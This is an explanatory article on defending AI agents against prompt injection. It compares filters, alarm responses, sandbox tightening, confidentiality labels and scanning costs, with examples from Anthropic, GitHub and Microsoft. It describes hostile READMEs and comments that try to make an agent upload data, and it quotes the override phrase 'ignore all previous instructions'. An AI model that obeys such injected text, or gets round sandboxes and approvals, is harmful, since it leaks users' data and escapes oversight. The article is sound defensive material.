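In Claude Code and Cowork, a small, fast model can inspect tool results as they pass through the proxies, and Anthropic says this model can be separate from the one that does the agent's reasoning. Anthropic recommends scanning tool results from the network as rigorously as web pages, even when the user trusts the tool. A remote tool can change after the user has approved it, so checking it only at installation isn't enough.

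None of these three descriptions includes results for the filter alone. Google tested its whole system before launch by planting injections in documents, emails and web pages, but gives no success rates. Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.7 and auto mode don't isolate the filter's effect either. GitHub's users can count the items their own filter withholds, but most of those are presumably harmless. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many attacks each filter stops that the rest of the system would have missed.

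### What to do after an alarm

The damage from a false alarm depends on what the program does next. Suppose a detector flags a README while an agent is repairing a build:

| Response | If the README is hostile | If the README is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Block it | The instruction never reaches the model | The agent has to guess the build steps or give up |
| Remove the suspicious passage | The attack fails if the program removed the right words | The agent may follow incomplete steps |
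| Add a warning label | The model may still obey | The agent can continue, perhaps too cautiously |
| Ask the user | The user may approve it without reading | The work stops until the user answers |
| Tighten the sandbox | The model may obey, but the sandbox refuses the upload | The agent can continue until it needs a refused action |

Blocking wastes the most work when it happens late. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes a second check, after the agent has finished, in which an AI model looks for injections, leaked secrets and malicious code in the agent's output. A single alarm stops the workflow and blocks all its proposed changes to GitHub. The workflow also stops if the check fails. This is safe, but a false alarm can waste the whole run. The workflow's author can disable the check with one setting.

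Blocking also lets strangers obstruct an agent. Anyone who can comment on a public issue might make a detector withhold the whole discussion by writing "ignore all previous instructions". A filter that removes only one sentence, or one author's comment, is harder to abuse this way.

A warning label adds little overhead, but it works only if the model follows it. Experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that text written in the style of a user can influence the model more than the text's label does. Microsoft's labels avoid this weakness because a separate program uses them to allow or block each tool call.

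Asking the user works only if the questions are rare and clear, since Claude Code's users approve most of the requests they see. Anthropic found that its sandbox reduced these requests by 84%, and a detector that asks about every suspicious file would add some of them back. If most alarms are false, users will learn to dismiss them. Microsoft suggests showing where the untrusted text came from or who would gain access to private data, which at least gives the user something to judge. Even a careful answer doesn't help if the agent can act without waiting for it. GitHub (2026) calls its approvals for agents' changes to issues "a workflow convenience, not a security control", because an agent with permission to change issues can skip the review.

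Tightening the sandbox for the rest of the task is the best response when the agent needs the text but can do without some of its permissions. Microsoft's system does this without a detector. In an experimental mode of GitHub's Copilot command-line agent, the harness keeps a label for everything the agent has read and updates it after each tool result. Once the agent has read both an untrusted public issue and a private repository, it may no longer post in public. Work that involves only public repositories, or only private ones, is not interrupted.

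Microsoft uses sets of permitted readers to track confidentiality. In its example, Alex asks an agent to answer his emails. One email, from Priya, contains unpublished sales figures, and another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to know them. The agent's reply may draw on both, so only people who could read both emails may receive it:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent can't send the reply to Marco without asking Alex. The rule prevents a leak even though no email is hostile, and it works against injections regardless of their wording. But it also stops a reply to Marco about lunch, because the label depends on what the agent has read, not on what it writes. To reduce this problem, a developer can have a separate model read one email and return only the fact the agent needs.

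In the README example, the harness could respond to an alarm by allowing downloads from known software sources and blocking all uploads. A legitimate repair would probably still succeed. This would be too late if the agent had already sent the data, and it wouldn't stop the agent from writing bad code.

### Delay, repeated scans and other running costs

Anthropic acknowledges that live inspection adds delay, but gives no figure. If each scan takes 0.3 seconds and a turn includes 200 tool calls, the agent waits an extra minute. A harness could reduce the delay by sending the text to the model during the scan and holding back any tool call until the scan finishes. This works for catching injections but not for redacting secrets, because the provider would already have them.

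The amount of text to scan depends on where the filter runs. Suppose each of the 200 calls adds 500 tokens to the prompt. A filter in the harness scans each result once, or 100,000 tokens in all. A proxy that rescans the whole conversation before every model request scans

500 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 500 × 20,100 = 10,050,000 tokens

which is about 100 times as many. The proxy can avoid most of this by remembering which messages it has already checked. Some rescanning may still be worthwhile, since an attacker can split an instruction between two files that each look harmless.

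Changing earlier text can also make the model slower and more expensive to run, because the provider can reuse its computation only up to the first change. If a sanitiser changes a word 20,000 tokens into a 100,000-token prompt, the provider has to process the remaining 80,000 again. A harness can avoid this by cleaning each result once, before adding it to the prompt, and a proxy with fixed rules avoids it by making the same changes every time. A proxy that uses a language model to rewrite the conversation at each step may produce slightly different wording, so the provider may repeatedly have to reprocess text.

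Source-based filtering can reduce costs because the model doesn't process what the filter withholds. GitHub says this can make prompts much smaller in a busy public project, though it gives no measurements.

Privacy depends on who runs the filter. An outside scanning service receives the same source code, emails and customer records as the agent, so one more company has to protect them. A small model on the user's own machine avoids this, as does a filter run by a provider that already receives the text. GitHub's check on the agent's output uses the same AI engine as the main workflow by default. This normally avoids sharing data with another company, but the checker may have the same weaknesses as the agent.

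Silent changes to code are a particular problem for programmers. If a bug report says that `<button>` doesn't respond, GitHub's cleaning turns it into `(button)`, and an agent that searches the project for `(button)` may find nothing. The cleaning also replaces addresses such as `http://localhost:8080`, which developers use to test programs on their own machines, with `(redacted)`. In that case, the agent can at least see that something is missing. The cleaning applies to the text that starts the workflow, so the agent can still read the correct characters in the project's files.

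### What the guidance recommends, and Willison's objection

AWS recommends sanitising and validating user input, and rates the risk of not doing so as high. It also suggests limiting prompt length and the number of requests, which slows repeated attacks. To counter prompt injection, OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, recommends filtering inputs and outputs, limiting privileges and requiring human approval for risky actions. Both present filtering as one of several defences.

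Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", objects to products that promise to catch 95% of attacks. He argues that 95% is a failing grade in web security because attackers keep trying until they find an attack in the remaining 5%. Rittenhouse and Johnson similarly write that "the model is never the control". They consider the most important safeguard to be a rule that refuses every tool call unless a policy allows it.

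Willison's objection is strongest when a customer buys a filter and then relaxes other controls. Anthropic encourages sandbox users to do something similar. It says a tight boundary lets them supervise the agent less, and it offers a container in which Claude Code can run unattended. Less supervision is reasonable when the operating system enforces the boundary, but a customer who supervises less because of a filter may end up worse off than before.

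In the earlier invented example, a sandbox that blocked 95% of the harm left 0.5 incidents, and adding a filter that caught 80% of the 10 texts that would fool the model reduced this to 0.1. If the customer then loosens the sandbox so that it blocks only 70% of the harm, the result is

10 × (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.7) = 0.6 incidents

which is more than with the original sandbox and no filter. With this filter, the customer loses the whole benefit once the sandbox lets through 25% of the harm instead of 5%. With the weaker filter from the same example, which catches only 20% of those texts, the benefit disappears at just 6.25%.
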